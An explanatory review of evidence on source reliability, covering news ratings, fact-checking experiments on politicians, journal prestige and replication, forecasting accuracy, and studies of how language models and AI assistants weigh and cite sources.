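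The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline strongly implied that the vaccine was to blame. The *Tribune* scores 0.87 on Lin and colleagues' combined scale, slightly higher than *The New York Times*, so an assistant that filtered sites by rating would have let the story through.

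Allen, Watts and Rand measured exposure and persuasion, not error rates. An outlet that misleads a million readers in one story out of a hundred will mislead people as often as an outlet that misleads ten thousand readers in every story. But an assistant with one page from each should still trust the first outlet much more, so the study is no reason to treat mainstream newspapers and misinformation sites as equally reliable. The study also relied on predicted vaccination intentions, not records of who got vaccinated.

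Goel, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, looked at what people do with stories from reliable outlets. They studied links that a panel of American Twitter users shared between 2018 and 2021, and compared mainstream articles that were especially popular with people who also shared fake news to other articles from the same outlets. They used software to search the articles for narratives, meaning simple statements about who does what to whom, such as "vaccines harm people". They also used it to check each narrative against narratives from fake news and from claims that fact-checkers had found false.

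The articles that fake-news sharers liked contained an average of 0.94 of these narratives, compared with 0.58 in the other articles. Goel and colleagues treat the 0.58 as background noise, because any two articles about vaccines will use some of the same language. The difference remained when they allowed for the politics of each article's audience. It shows that articles from the same group of outlets vary in how useful they are to people who want to mislead, which a single score for each outlet can't capture. It doesn't show that the articles were false or that their writers meant to mislead anyone.

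In 2022 the *Washington Post* ran the headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". This was true, and it is to be expected when most people have had a vaccine that works. Suppose that 90% of people are vaccinated and that the vaccine cuts the risk of death by 80%. Then 18 vaccinated people will die for every 10 unvaccinated people who do, so the vaccinated will make up 64% of deaths. The newspaper later changed the headline. An assistant that repeated the original headline without this explanation would mislead its user, even though it quoted a reputable source correctly.

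Other articles became misleading with age. In 2020, people who claimed that postal voting was fraudulent shared a 2012 *New York Times* article about faulty postal ballots. Some of them emphasised the newspaper's name to make their case more convincing, although the newspaper hadn't made their claim. An assistant can guard against this by checking the date and opening the article, but the domain rating won't help because it is the same for old and new articles.

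Stories from reputable outlets also spread more widely. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) traced stories across news websites and found that reliable and mixed-reliability sites did the most to set the topics that other sites took up. A misleading headline in a major newspaper may therefore appear on many other pages, which an assistant could mistake for independent sources.

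### Separating the worst sites from the rest

Domain ratings might identify the worst sites well but rank respectable ones poorly. Lin and colleagues' published examples allow a small test of this because they include several raters' scores for the same sites.

| Site | Fact-checkers | Ad Fontes Media | Media Bias/Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| *The Washington Post* | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
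| *USA Today* | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Common Dreams | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Breitbart | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

All three raters put the four newspapers above Breitbart and Before It's News, but the fact-checkers and Ad Fontes Media ranked those four in exactly opposite orders. The fact-checkers put *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* first and the *Chicago Tribune* last, while Ad Fontes Media put the *Tribune* first and the other two last, though its scores were close together. High correlations across thousands of sites can hide such disagreements because the large gap between good and bad sites largely determines the correlation.

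Ratings in the middle of the range fit the hypothesis less well. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, got 0.03 from the fact-checkers, almost as low as Before It's News, but 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check, the same as *The Washington Post*. So the raters disagree even about which sites are among the worst. Seven sites chosen as illustrations can't show how common such disagreements are, and the fact-checkers may have been unfamiliar with Common Dreams.

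*Misinformation and Polarization around COVID-19 vaccines in France, Germany, and Italy* (2024) provides some other evidence of a broad division. In tweets from these countries about vaccines, NewsGuard's ratings of the linked sites tended to form two clusters. The study classified sites with 30 points or fewer as low-credibility and those with 60 or more as high-credibility, and left the sites in between out of both groups.

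Leaving out sites with middling scores is safer than using a single cutoff. A site with 57.5 points on NewsGuard's scale that starts naming its writers rises to 62.5, crossing the cutoff of 60 without becoming more accurate. Luehring and colleagues found that labeling sites only as trustworthy or untrustworthy can distort trends over time, and they recommend using the full scores. An assistant could use the full scores and still ignore differences of a few points, especially near the top of the scale.

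The hypothesis is roughly right about the extremes and about the ranking of respectable newspapers, but it overstates how well raters distinguish the sites in between. All this evidence is indirect, since it comes mostly from raters' opinions and from surveys that included no bad sites. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could draw stories at random from outlets across the full range of ratings, remove the outlets' names, and have people check the claims against documents and recordings. They would also need to score serious errors separately from misspelled names, because an outlet's rating may predict one much better than the other.

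## Do reputation and fear of exposure predict accuracy in politics, science and forecasting?

A respected newspaper may be accurate because its journalists fear getting caught in an error, or it may be respected because it was already accurate. Comparing outlets by their ratings can't show which explanation is right. An assistant choosing between two sources with long records doesn't need to know, because it only has to pick the more accurate one. But a newly elected mayor has a career to lose and no track record, so the assistant can rely on the mayor's stake only if stakes cause accuracy. To test whether they do, researchers have to raise the stakes for some people at random and compare their accuracy with everyone else's.

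### Warning politicians about fact-checkers

*The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) describes such an experiment on 1,169 state legislators from nine US states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had a local affiliate. In the months before the November 2012 election, a third of the legislators received three letters warning that politicians caught making questionable statements risked their reputations and their seats. The letters included examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "Pants on Fire". Another third received letters that mentioned only a study of campaign accuracy, and the rest received no letters. The warnings made legislators think about the probability of exposure and the loss it would bring, without changing either.

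During the campaign, PolitiFact or the press questioned the accuracy of 5 of the roughly 390 legislators who got the warnings (1.3%) and 22 of the roughly 780 who didn't (2.8%). At the higher rate, about 11 of the warned legislators would have had their accuracy questioned, so the effect amounts to about six people. By the researchers' main test, which looked only for a reduction, chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. The more usual two-sided test would double that to about 6%. On PolitiFact's ratings alone, the count was 4 warned legislators against 14 unwarned, a difference that could easily be luck.

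The experiment also measured criticism of legislators' accuracy, which is much rarer than false statements. PolitiFact rated only 26 of the 1,169 legislators during the campaign, and nobody checked everything the others said. The warned legislators appeared in the news about as often as their colleagues, so the letters don't seem to have silenced them. But the letters may have led them to make fewer specific claims, which Nyhan and Reifler had no way to detect.

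*Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026), an Italian experiment, collected all the public statements by 55 mid-ranking members of parliament reported by news agencies over 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, the researchers picked one member at random from those who had said something false the week before. Pagella Politica, Italy's main fact-checking organisation, then published a check of the false statement and tagged the member on Twitter. Advertisements aimed at the streets around parliament publicised the fact-checking to the other members, so that all of them knew fact-checkers were watching but only some had been checked publicly.

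Members who went through this made fewer false statements afterwards, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Some improvement was likely anyway, because politicians picked after a bad week tend to do better the next. But the improvement was less than half as large among members who could have been picked but weren't. Correct statements didn't become rarer, so exposure doesn't seem to have deterred politicians from telling the truth, as the threat of a lawsuit might deter a newspaper.

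Exposure did make the members vaguer. They said less overall, and a larger share of what they said was impossible to check. Across this experiment and two related datasets, only 2,257 of 62,918 statements (3.6%) were verifiable, and 448 of those were false.

Mattozzi and colleagues doubt that the members simply learned they had their facts wrong, because those who had already received a bad fact-check in the previous year responded at least as strongly as the others. They think each further exposure may hurt a politician more than the last. But only ten members were exposed, so comparing subgroups of them provides weak evidence for either explanation.

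The Italian result is a reason for an assistant to give a little more weight to specific claims by politicians whom fact-checkers follow closely. It is also a reason to keep politicians' vague statements vague when reporting them. A minister who says the country is "turning the corner" on unemployment has not given a figure that can be checked. If the assistant writes that unemployment is falling, according to the minister, it attributes to her a claim she may have deliberately avoided making.

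### What a falsehood costs the person who spreads it

Politicians have some reason to fear exposure. In three studies of false claims about abortion, *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) found that fact-checks lowered people's opinion of the political figures who had made the claims. But people who think less of a politician may still vote for them, and a fact-check can only affect people who see it.

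Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020), in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, measured how much sharing false stories reduces trust in outlets and ordinary people. They showed Americans three or four news stories from an invented outlet or acquaintance and asked how far they trusted the source on a seven-point scale. Adding one false story to three true ones lowered trust by 0.98 points, while adding one true story to three false ones raised it by only 0.30. Politics made little difference to the drop, which was 0.95 points even when the stories favoured the participant's own party.

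These results suggest that a source can't easily offset an occasional falsehood with true stories. But the participants didn't learn which stories were false until the end, so they had to judge by how the stories sounded. The researchers had also chosen false stories that people found implausible. The experiment therefore measured how much publishing something that sounds false harms a source's reputation. A plausible lie might not have hurt it at all, and a true report of something astonishing might have hurt it just as much as a false one. The same problem tempts Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspapers to suppress surprising findings.

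In two further experiments, participants said how much they would want to be paid for their contacts to see various stories. An average of 71% wanted at least $10 for false stories about COVID-19, compared with 57% for true ones, which suggests that most of the reluctance was about sharing any news. Reputation still seemed to matter. People wanted more money to share a false story from their own account than to have an anonymous account share it, and this gap was smaller for true stories. The payments were hypothetical, and Altay and colleagues call for studies of what people actually share.

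A person can also care about reputation without caring much about accuracy. In *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback*, Asako, Kamijo and colleagues (2026) model social media users who don't know how reliable their own sources are. In the model, users with bad sources gradually learn from likes and negative comments to stop sharing, but more fake news spreads when users want a good reputation than when they want to be accurate.

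### Do prestigious journals publish more reliable science?

Scientists compete to publish in journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, which can reject most of the papers they receive. Brembs (2018) reviewed the evidence in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* and concluded that these journals are not the most reliable, although an assistant might reasonably expect them to be. He ranked journals by impact factor, which is based on how often other papers cite a journal and closely matches scientists' own opinions of prestige.

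The most striking evidence is the least useful. Prestigious journals retract more of their papers than other journals do, and most of those retractions are for fraud. But a retraction requires both an error and somebody who finds it:

retraction rate = rate of serious errors × chance that someone exposes them

Suppose a famous journal and an obscure one each publish 10,000 papers, 100 of them badly wrong. If readers expose 10% of the errors in the famous journal and 1% in the obscure one, the famous journal will retract ten papers and the obscure one will retract one. The famous journal looks ten times worse, although its papers are just as reliable. Even if it had half as many errors, it would still retract five times as many papers. The same problem affects smaller corrections. *Corrigendum* (Brembs, 2018) fixed a sentence in Brembs's own article that gave the acceptance rate of top journals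 as their rejection rate. The same mistake in an obscure article might have gone uncorrected because nobody noticed it.

Brembs thinks scrutiny explains only a small part of the pattern. If extra readers were the cause, they should also produce extra citations, since citing a paper is far easier than forcing a retraction. Yet journal rank accounts for about 20% of the variation in citations and almost 80% of the variation in retractions. This comparison is weaker than it looks. The impact factor is roughly an average of a journal's citations, so the 20% must refer to individual papers, whose citation counts vary enormously. A retraction rate is calculated for a whole journal, and averaging over thousands of papers removes most of the variation between them.

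Journals retract only about 0.05% of papers, so the rest provide better evidence. Crystallographers can score a published model of a molecule by how far it departs from known distances between atoms. By this measure, *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and two other leading journals published significantly worse models than average, even after allowing for the difficulty of each molecule. Among 81 studies linking genes to psychiatric traits, those in higher-ranked journals tended to have smaller samples and exaggerate effects more. Among 2,671 papers on animal experiments, those in higher-ranked journals were less likely to report randomly assigning animals to groups.

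Some results favour prestigious journals. They publish fewer duplicated images, a common sign of carelessness or fraud, and two of four studies in medicine found that they met more of the criteria for good evidence. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, also found fewer statistical errors in these journals. They used software to recalculate results in 45,144 psychology and neuroscience articles, and counted only errors that changed whether a result was statistically significant. The lowest-ranked journals had about four such errors per 100 tests, and the highest-ranked had just under two. Most of the improvement came at the bottom of the ranking, with virtually none above an impact factor of 2.

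The same study examined 190 attempts to replicate published findings by repeating the research. Only 42% succeeded, and findings from higher-ranked journals did somewhat worse. When Dougherty and Horne tested the impact factor on its own, however, the evidence fell within the range they regard as uninformative. These results don't give an assistant reason to distrust *Nature*, but it can infer little from the journal's name about whether a particular experiment will replicate.

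Prestigious journals could publish a larger share of false findings than equally careful journals because they favour surprising results. Suppose that researchers at both kinds of journal detect 80% of real effects and mistakenly report an effect in 5% of cases where none exists. If a journal specialises in plausible hypotheses, half of which are true, 94% of its positive results will be correct. If another journal prefers startling hypotheses, a tenth of which are true, only 64% will be. If the second journal is the more famous one, an assistant that trusts its results more for that reason will be adjusting in the wrong direction.

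*Deep impact* describes a common sequence in which a high-ranking journal publishes a large effect, and lower-ranked journals then publish replications that find a weaker effect or none. If the assistant sorts papers by prestige, it will rank the original above the studies that corrected it.

The largest recent test covers the social sciences. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 well-known journals. About 49% of the papers replicated by the usual standard of a statistically significant result in the same direction, while other standards gave rates from 29% to 75%. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Most of the replications were large enough to detect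 an effect of the original size, so small samples can't explain many of the failures. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong, since people and circumstances change. Still, publication in a respectable journal isn't enough reason for an assistant to present a single social science finding as established.

Another part of the same project suggests that a journal's policy on sharing data or code is a more useful sign. Saunders reports in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)* that researchers who reran published analyses got exactly the same results for 70.5% of papers in journals with such policies, and for 40.7% in journals without them. Scientists who know that strangers can rerun their analysis have more reason to get it right. But the policies may also be more common in fields that were already careful, so the gap probably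 overstates the effect of adopting one. Getting the same results also shows only that the authors did their calculations correctly, and they could still have had a bad sample.

These studies mostly compare journals that have editors and reviewers, much as Maier's newspaper surveys compared respectable newspapers, so they don't show that an assistant should treat a paper in a recognised journal like an anonymous web page. Among papers in such journals, the assistant would do better to look at sample size, whether the data are public, and whether anyone has repeated the study.

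### Famous experts and scored forecasters

Forecasts are easier to judge than scientific papers because they can be checked against what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who gave advice or commentary on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. The experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues and, if anything, less accurate.

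Tetlock argued that the habits that make someone a good television guest also make their forecasts worse. Experts who interpreted everything through one big idea told clear, confident stories. Those who drew on many ideas and kept qualifying their claims were more accurate, but harder to fit into an interview. Inaccurate forecasts could have damaged famous experts' reputations, but audiences rarely went back to check. Like the Italian politicians, the experts could also protect themselves with vague language, such as "a serious possibility of a crisis in the coming years", which is almost impossible to prove wrong.

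A forecasting tournament removes this escape by asking for a probability on a precise question with a deadline. A common way to mark the answer is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% earns a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster really believes that the probability is q but announces r. On average she should expect a penalty of

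q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

She can't change q(1 − q), which reflects her uncertainty. The other term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only if she says what she believes. If she believes 60% and announces 90% to sound authoritative, her expected penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.33. Exposure is certain once the question closes, and the loss grows with the size of the exaggeration, so even a forecaster with a modest reputation has a reason to be honest.

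The incentive changes when only the winner is rewarded. A forecaster who wants to finish first out of a thousand may do best to announce extreme probabilities and hope to get lucky, because a cautious forecast seldom wins. An assistant should therefore judge forecasters by their scores over many questions and ignore a single spectacular success.

IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament on world events from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of several thousand volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, and each year named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". Few of them were well known. About 70% of them stayed in the top group from one year to the next, compared with the 2% or so expected if the scores had been due to luck. So unlike fame, a scored record predicted later accuracy on similar questions.

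That could still be because scoring identifies good forecasters without improving anybody. In an experiment published in 2017, Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their results, their reasoning, both, or neither. Those who had to answer for something were more accurate than those who didn't. Answering for results improved accuracy more than answering for reasoning did, and the gap grew over time, as one would expect if people need repeated feedback to learn.

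### When somebody keeps score

Sources seem to be most accurate when they make claims that others can check, learn the result quickly, and answer to an audience that tracks their accuracy. Tournament forecasters have all these advantages, while television pundits usually have none. The comparison is loose because the two groups differ in many other ways, but the experiments support the same conclusion. Members of the Italian parliament changed their behaviour within weeks of a public check, and forecasters improved when they had to answer for their results.

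Being checkable alone doesn't make work accurate. Anyone with the right software can score a published crystal structure, yet several of the most prestigious journals published worse structures than average. Presumably the people whose opinion mattered to the researchers, such as editors and hiring committees, looked at the journal's name rather than the score. Quick feedback doesn't ensure accuracy either if the audience wants something else, as Fox News found when its viewers resented a correct projection.

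These conditions have little to do with the size of a reputation. Suppose the retired water chemist posted the probability that the town's water would fail each test, a week before the laboratory announced the result, and kept her running score at the top of her blog. She would have very little money at stake, but her 300 readers would see every mistake within days. A famous columnist who wrote that the water "raises troubling questions" would have far more to lose, but almost no chance of being caught in a mistake, because the claim is too vague to be proved wrong.

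## Which sources do language models prefer, and which do they cite?

Language models learn from text that contains many opinions about newspapers, journals and websites but few scored records of their accuracy. To find out how much weight a model gives a source, researchers change only the source named for a piece of information and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Invented facts from invented sources

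It is hard to test which sources a model prefers using real facts and real newspapers, because its training data may contain the answer or opinions about the newspaper. Schuster and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing both. They made tables describing 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other things, then changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. They attributed the tables to made-up government agencies, newspapers, individuals and social media users.

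They defined a model's source preference as the change in probability that the names cause:

source preference = probability of an answer with the names attached − probability of the same answer without them

Suppose a model gives a 50% probability to the birth date in one of two tables when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 65% when that table comes from a civil registry and the other from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues showed the model every pair in both orders so that a tendency to favour the first table wouldn't distort the average.

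All 13 models preferred a table with any kind of source to one marked as having none. When both tables had sources, government agencies generally came first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Every model also tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's academic title, age and gender made little difference.

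In the lead case, this order would put the water department's all-clear ahead of the newspaper's report, although the department has more reason to hide a failure. But the experiment used neutral facts like birth dates, for which a civil registry is a good source, so it doesn't show that a model would believe an agency about its own failings. Schuster and colleagues also say that no single ranking is right in every context.

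The models were four sizes of Qwen2.5, three of OLMo-2, three of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and three of Gemma 3. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released successors.

### One source, two copies

Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media side an advantage in numbers. The government agency's table always appeared once, while the conflicting claim appeared in one of three ways.

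| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| One table naming two users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables naming different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables naming the same user | 30.0 points |

Every model came to prefer the social media claim when the table appeared twice, even if both copies came from one account. When a single table named two users, the models still preferred the government's claim. Adding a second user raised the preference for the social media claim by about 4 to 6 points, while adding a second copy of the text raised it by about 28 to 30.

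This repetition bias is almost the opposite of how evidence should be weighed, because a second copy of the same post, unlike a second independent witness, adds no evidence. A reader who moved from 50% to 80% on seeing the copy would be treating it as four times likelier to appear if the claim were true than if it were false. People make a similar mistake, called the illusory truth effect, but an assistant's search results are especially likely to contain copies, since a single press release can appear on dozens of websites.

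Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. They trained a copy of a model to match the original's answers, using

training loss = 0.2 × D(no repetition) + 0.8 × D(repetition)

where D measures how far the copy's probabilities are from those the original gave *without* repetition. The first term penalises the copy for losing the original's source preferences, and the second for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

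Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut repetition bias by 79.2% in comparisons between a government agency and a table with no source. The shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. In comparisons between the agency and a social media user, the bias fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. The remedy therefore worked for kinds of source that weren't in the training examples, which included only newspapers and individuals.

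Schuster and colleagues tried this on only one model, Gemma-3-4B, among their smallest. They also point out that a program could have deleted the duplicate table in their experiment. On the web, copies often differ in wording, so an assistant would have to decide whether two similar articles had the same origin before discounting either.

### Real names on the same content

Invented names can show how a model treats newspapers in general, but not how it treats a particular outlet such as the BBC. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with the names of real news outlets, journals and shops. The models included GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano and small versions of Llama, Phi, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, all since superseded by newer models.

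In one test, the models chose between research papers that were identical except for the journal name. *The New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about medicine and 19% when they were about computer vision. Similarly, the electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. So the models adjusted for the subject rather than just picking the most famous name, as they should if they were estimating reliability. They adjusted less for news outlets.

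Because the papers were equivalent and the model had to choose one, even a slight preference for a journal could produce a rate of 96%. Testing whether a journal's name can outweigh content requires papers that differ in content.

Khan and colleagues gave models coverage of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that sets articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. The models picked one of three articles about each event, with the outlets' names hidden, shown correctly or swapped. Showing the names strongly affected the choices of most models, particularly the larger ones. Models picked articles from right-leaning outlets more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Some of what looks like political bias in a model's choice of articles is therefore a preference for particular outlets, regardless of what they wrote.

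Telling the models not to favour any news source did little, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. But prompts worked well in another of the researchers' tests, where models chose between Amazon sellers. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48%. It may be easier to steer a model towards information in its prompt than away from an association it learned in training.

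### Newer models and live searches

An agent that runs its own searches seldom has to choose between identical items. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) had 12 models carry out 4,822 searches for products, hotels and academic papers, but not news. Some of the models were recent, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, while others, such as Llama 3.1 8B, were old by then.

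The researchers removed the sources' names and had another model judge which of the user's requirements each result met. They compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. All 12 models preferred products from Walmart, but only two preferred those from Target, a similar chain. Ten preferred Booking.com for hotels, and half avoided Expedia.

Some agents passed over better items because of these preferences. Song and colleagues examined pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one. Agents chose the worse item 68% of the time at the median when it came from a source they preferred and the better item came from one they avoided. When the sources were reversed, they chose the worse item 2% of the time. Part of this gap is built in, because the researchers inferred each agent's preferred sources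 from its choices in the same searches.

Swapping the names avoids that problem. The agent was 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to choose the same product when it carried a preferred shop's name instead of an avoided one's. For academic papers, the difference was 9 to 21 points. In the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences, so this weakness doesn't look like it disappears as models improve.

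Song and colleagues also showed how training can create such a preference. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products labelled with the names of imaginary shops. In one version, one shop's name was on the better product 80% of the time. The models later chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good. When the name had been on the better product half the time, no preference developed. Although the models were never rewarded for trusting a shop, they learned a real pattern in its record and applied it where it no longer helped.

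A source's record is more useful when the page leaves something out. When a product's price was missing, some agents reasoned that a shop they preferred was usually cheap. Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both products, and the five models they tested then chose the preferred shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. That drop is appropriate, because the agents no longer had to infer the price from the shop's name. But they still chose the preferred shop 59% to 94% of the time, so the missing price explained only part of the preference.

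Telling the agents that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices made almost no difference. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap lowered the preferred shop's share by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one bias with another and could mislead the agents if the other shop is expensive.

### When an expert endorses the wrong answer

An expert's endorsement can also override a model's own reasoning. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested models on questions with known answers, adding endorsements from people with different levels of expertise. The greater the endorser's stated expertise, the more the endorsement affected the models' accuracy. When a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong answer to a medical exam question, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, became more confident in that answer. Models that reason step by step before answering were about as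 susceptible as the others.

Some of this deference may be sensible. If a model gets 60% of medical questions right and physicians get 90%, the model should usually follow the physician. That policy will look like a failure in an experiment where the physician is wrong, even though it would make the model more accurate in ordinary use.

This defence is weaker for mathematics, where the models were most susceptible. Loi's distinction between verification and testimony implies that an expert's name should matter least there, because the model can check the answer by solving the problem. A model that can't solve it may still be wise to defer, and stronger models may be less susceptible. But an assistant that can do the calculation should do it before considering who endorsed the result.

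### Asking a model whom it trusts

Asking a model to rate a source is much simpler than running thousands of comparisons. Yang and Menczer (2023) did this for 7,523 news sites in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. They gave each model only the site's web domain and asked for a score between 0 and 1. They later updated the study with nine models from 2024, all now superseded: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, o1-mini, two Gemini models and three sizes of Llama 3.1.

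The models agreed with one another much more than with human experts. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other and 0.50 with the combined expert ratings that Lin and colleagues compiled. Yang and Menczer suggest that models summarise descriptions of the sites from their training text. The models probably share much of that text, so high scores for Reuters from nine models are not nine independent opinions.

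A correlation of 0.50 is only moderate and leaves room for many errors. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Larger models more often reported that they didn't know a site, and all nine rated only 41% of the list. Reporting that a site is unknown is usually better than guessing, but an assistant would still need a way to handle pages from sites it couldn't rate.

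Relative to the experts' ratings, seven of the nine also scored left-leaning American outlets higher than right-leaning ones. Telling a model to answer as a Republican reversed this bias, while telling it to answer as a political independent usually reduced it and brought the scores slightly closer to the experts'. Because the bias is measured against the experts' ratings, it could partly reflect experts rating conservative outlets too generously. Still, it fits the pattern Khan and colleagues found in the choice of news stories.

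A model's stated opinion of a source is also an imperfect guide to how it uses that source. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the models' behaviour when facts conflicted. The stated preference was in the same direction but stronger in 139 of 195 comparisons, and in the opposite direction in 38. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to those with more followers when choosing articles. Several models treated a newspaper's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding date. Researchers who want to know how an assistant weights its sources should therefore observe how it answers questions rather than rely on asking it.

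### What assistants cite

Citations show which sources made it through every step from the search query to the finished answer. In the second half of 2025, Vykopal and colleagues put each of their 100 debunked claims to four assistants in six wordings, producing 600 conversations per assistant. The claims covered health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine, and local stories.

| Assistant | Sources cited | Credible | Low credibility | Fact-checking sites | Conversations with a disinformation source |
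|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8,416 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 27.0% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 12,103 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 23.6% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 3,592 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 35.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 4,587 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 15.8% | 4% |

All four assistants rarely cited low-rated sites. But GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, compared with Perplexity's 6, so it had more chances to include a low-rated one. The harm also depended on how much an assistant relied on these sites. Qwen Chat rarely cited them, but in the answers where it did, they supported about 60% of its factual statements.

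The war in Ukraine was among the weakest topics. The assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources on it, roughly three quarters of them linked to Russian propaganda outlets. GPT-5's share of credible citations rose from 70% to 86% when it switched to its slower "thinking" mode. But it made that switch by itself in only 58 of the 600 conversations, so those conversations may have involved claims that had better sources available. OpenAI has since superseded both models tested.

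These results probably overstate how well the assistants perform. The researchers took their claims from fact-checkers' articles, so every question had a credible page that addressed it directly, but a fact-checker is unlikely to have written about the resident's water test.

An assistant's results depend a lot on which questions it is asked. Perplexity had the best citations in this study, but The Decoder reports that it repeated false claims almost half the time in a NewsGuard test in August 2025. In one case, it presented an invented quotation attributed to the speaker of Moldova's parliament as fact and cited social media posts as evidence. NewsGuard tested claims from active propaganda campaigns, while Vykopal and colleagues mostly used claims that had been circulating for years.

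### Tests from 2026

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers newer products and newer falsehoods. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026, they put the questions to the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They didn't give model numbers, so it is hard to tell which of these systems have changed since.

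The chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They failed to challenge the falsehood at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). NPR counted a page of search results as a failure if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, and 18 of 120 pages, or 15%, failed. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links, though Google's were mostly right and Bing's mostly wrong. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, which is fair because the test measured resistance to propaganda, not everyday accuracy.

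The chatbots' advantage doesn't seem to have come from choosing better sources. NPR found that, for the most part, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. The advantage must have come largely from how the chatbots used the pages, or from what their models had already learned. Claude was a partial exception, because state-aligned sources appeared more often in its failures than in its successful answers. Either those sources misled it, or it cited them because it could find nothing better.

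The language of the question may also matter. When NPR asked ChatGPT in English how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, it noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked about the petition in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed, and Copilot cited a site in a network of fake news sites. Since these were different assistants, the comparison can't separate the effect of language from the effect of the model.

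Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published its own results in August 2026. Starting in February, its staff used developer channels to ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 about claims they were investigating. They asked once just before publishing each article and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months but didn't report how many questions they had asked, so the results don't give an error rate. Google called its models in the test out of date and found that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims.

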